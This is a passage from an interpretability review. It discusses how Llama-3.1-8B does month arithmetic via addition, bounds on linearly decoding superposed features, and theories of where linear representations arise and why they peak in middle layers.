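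A model could store months on a circle but calculate with something else. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) studied how Llama-3.1-8B answers questions such as "what month is six months after August?" They found that it adds 6 and 8 to get 14, then converts 14 to February, rather than moving six steps around the circle.

The main evidence comes from copying activations between prompts. The researchers found a small subspace in layer 18 that carries the sum, and copied its contents from "6+8=" into a question about months. The model then answered "February" about as reliably as it normally answers such questions. Copying in the other direction made it answer 14, or sometimes 114, in over 60% of cases, and it never answered with a month. The sums 3 and 15 also gave different numbers, although both correspond to March. The circle for the answer appeared at the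 last token only in layers 22 to 25, after the model had combined the month and the number in layer 18.

These results are compatible with those of Engels and colleagues, who changed the circle at the token for the starting day or month. Later layers can read August from the circle and then convert it to the number 8. Their interventions show that the model uses the circle as an input, but not which calculation follows.

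Curved features also contribute to the addition itself. Feucht and colleagues found circles on which a number's position repeats every 2, 5 or 10 steps, and changing that position changed the model's answers about months, days and hours. They had to make the circles ten times larger than normal for this to work, so other parts of the activation may also encode the sum.

### How many features fit?

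Even if every feature has its own direction, a linear functional may not be able to read them all. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, separate two assumptions that researchers often combine. Linear storage is the picture from *Toy Models of Superposition*, x = Σ z_j a_j, where feature j has strength z_j and direction a_j. Linear reading means that each feature also has a probe vector b_i whose reading is within ε of z_i. Under linear storage, this reading is

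b_i·x = z_i (b_i·a_i) + Σ z_j (b_i·a_j), with the sum over all j other than i.

The last term is interference from other features. For example, we can store three features in two dimensions along (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87), which are 120 degrees apart. If only the second feature is active, with strength 1, and we use the same three vectors as probes, the readings are −0.5, 1 and −0.5, even though the first and third features are absent.

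Other probes can reduce this error, but not below 1/3. The three directions add up to zero, so any probe's readings of them must also add up to zero. If a probe gives its own feature at least 1 − ε and the other two at least −ε, its readings add up to at least 1 − 3ε. Since they must add up to zero, ε is at least 1/3. A nonlinear decoder could do better if it can assume that only one feature is active, because it can then find the feature exactly from the line the activation lies on.

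Garg and colleagues work out how this difference grows when there are m features, of which at most k are active at once.

| Decoder | Dimensions needed, up to constant factors |
|---|---|
| Any | k log(m/k) are enough |
| Linear | k² log m are enough, and (k²/log k) log(m/k) are necessary |

The constants for linear decoding depend on ε. The factor of k² comes from adding up interference. If k features are active and each contributes less than ε/k, the total stays below ε. Random directions in d dimensions typically overlap by about 1/√d, so d has to grow with (k/ε)². The lower bound is harder to prove, because storage and probe vectors can differ. Garg and colleagues show that, with too few dimensions, some probe must have many features interfering with it in the same direction.

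The construction in their proof needs about 22,000 dimensions for a million features, with ten active at once and an error below 0.5. Squaring the number of features to a trillion doubles the number of dimensions needed, while doubling the number of active features quadruples it. A model can therefore store far more features than it has dimensions, but reading them linearly becomes difficult when many are active at once.

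These figures cover the worst case, in which all the interference has the same sign. If the overlaps were random and independent, ten active features in 4,096 dimensions would typically cause an error of only about 0.05. But adding a threshold, as a neuron does, doesn't avoid the lower bound. Garg and colleagues prove the same dependence on k and m for features that are either present or absent.

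Their results also limit what we can learn from the cosine between two feature vectors. Interference depends on the overlap between one feature's probe vector and another's storage vector. Garg and colleagues construct a case in which all the storage vectors point in nearly the same direction, all the probe vectors do too, and linear reading still works. This requires long vectors, because if all the vectors have length 1 and errors are small, each feature's two vectors must nearly coincide and different features must be nearly perpendicular. A pullback gives us a probe vector, so to predict how much other features disturb its readings, we would also need to know how the model stores them.

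### Where does linear structure come from?

How models learn to predict words may be part of the answer. *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (Jiang, Rajendran et al., 2024) studies the last layer, where the log-odds between two words equal the dot product of the final activation with the difference between the words' rows of W_U.

Suppose a text leaves the gender of the next word open, and the odds of female over male are the same for royalty as for other people. The model should then give "queen" over "king" the same log-odds as "woman" over "man". If this holds for many such texts, the difference vectors "queen" − "king" and "woman" − "man" must have equal dot products with each text's activation. The two vectors can differ only in directions orthogonal to these activations.

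In other texts the gender is clear, so the model should give one word of each pair a probability close to zero. This requires very large log-odds, so training keeps lengthening the difference vectors. Jiang and colleagues prove that, for a simplified loss and fixed activations, gradient descent turns all these vectors towards the direction that separates "female" texts from "male" ones by the widest margin. This direction depends on the texts and not on the pair of words, so it is the same for "queen" and "king" as for "woman" and "man".

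In simulations with three to seven concepts, the difference vectors for a concept had average cosines of at least 0.97. Jiang and colleagues also compared LLaMA-2's activations for translated texts with differences between its word vectors. The French–Spanish direction in the activations was most similar to related language directions in the word vectors, as predicted, but the cosines were much lower than in the simulations. The theory assumes that concepts have only two values and that each word determines the value of every concept. It also treats activations as freely adjustable vectors, whereas a transformer has to compute them.

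This theory doesn't explain why linear structure is often clearest in the middle layers, which Lee and colleagues consider an open problem. They note that probing and steering for sentiment work best in the middle of the network and then get worse, and that in one 28-layer model, probes and steering vectors for properties such as sycophancy and refusal worked best in layer 15. The clearest curved representations, by contrast, often came from the last layer.

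The theory and the experiments may partly be about different features. Jiang and colleagues define concepts by differences between possible next words, whereas many probes are trained to detect properties of the text so far, such as its sentiment. Such a property may be useful for computing the prediction in the middle layers and less useful at the end. That would explain why the property fades, but not why it was linear. Another possible cause of linearity is frequent co-occurrence in the training data, which is associated with more accurate linear maps for factual relations. There are also exceptions to the fading, such as the Othello model, where linear probes for "mine" and "yours" were 99.6% accurate at their best layer and 99.5% accurate at the last one measured.
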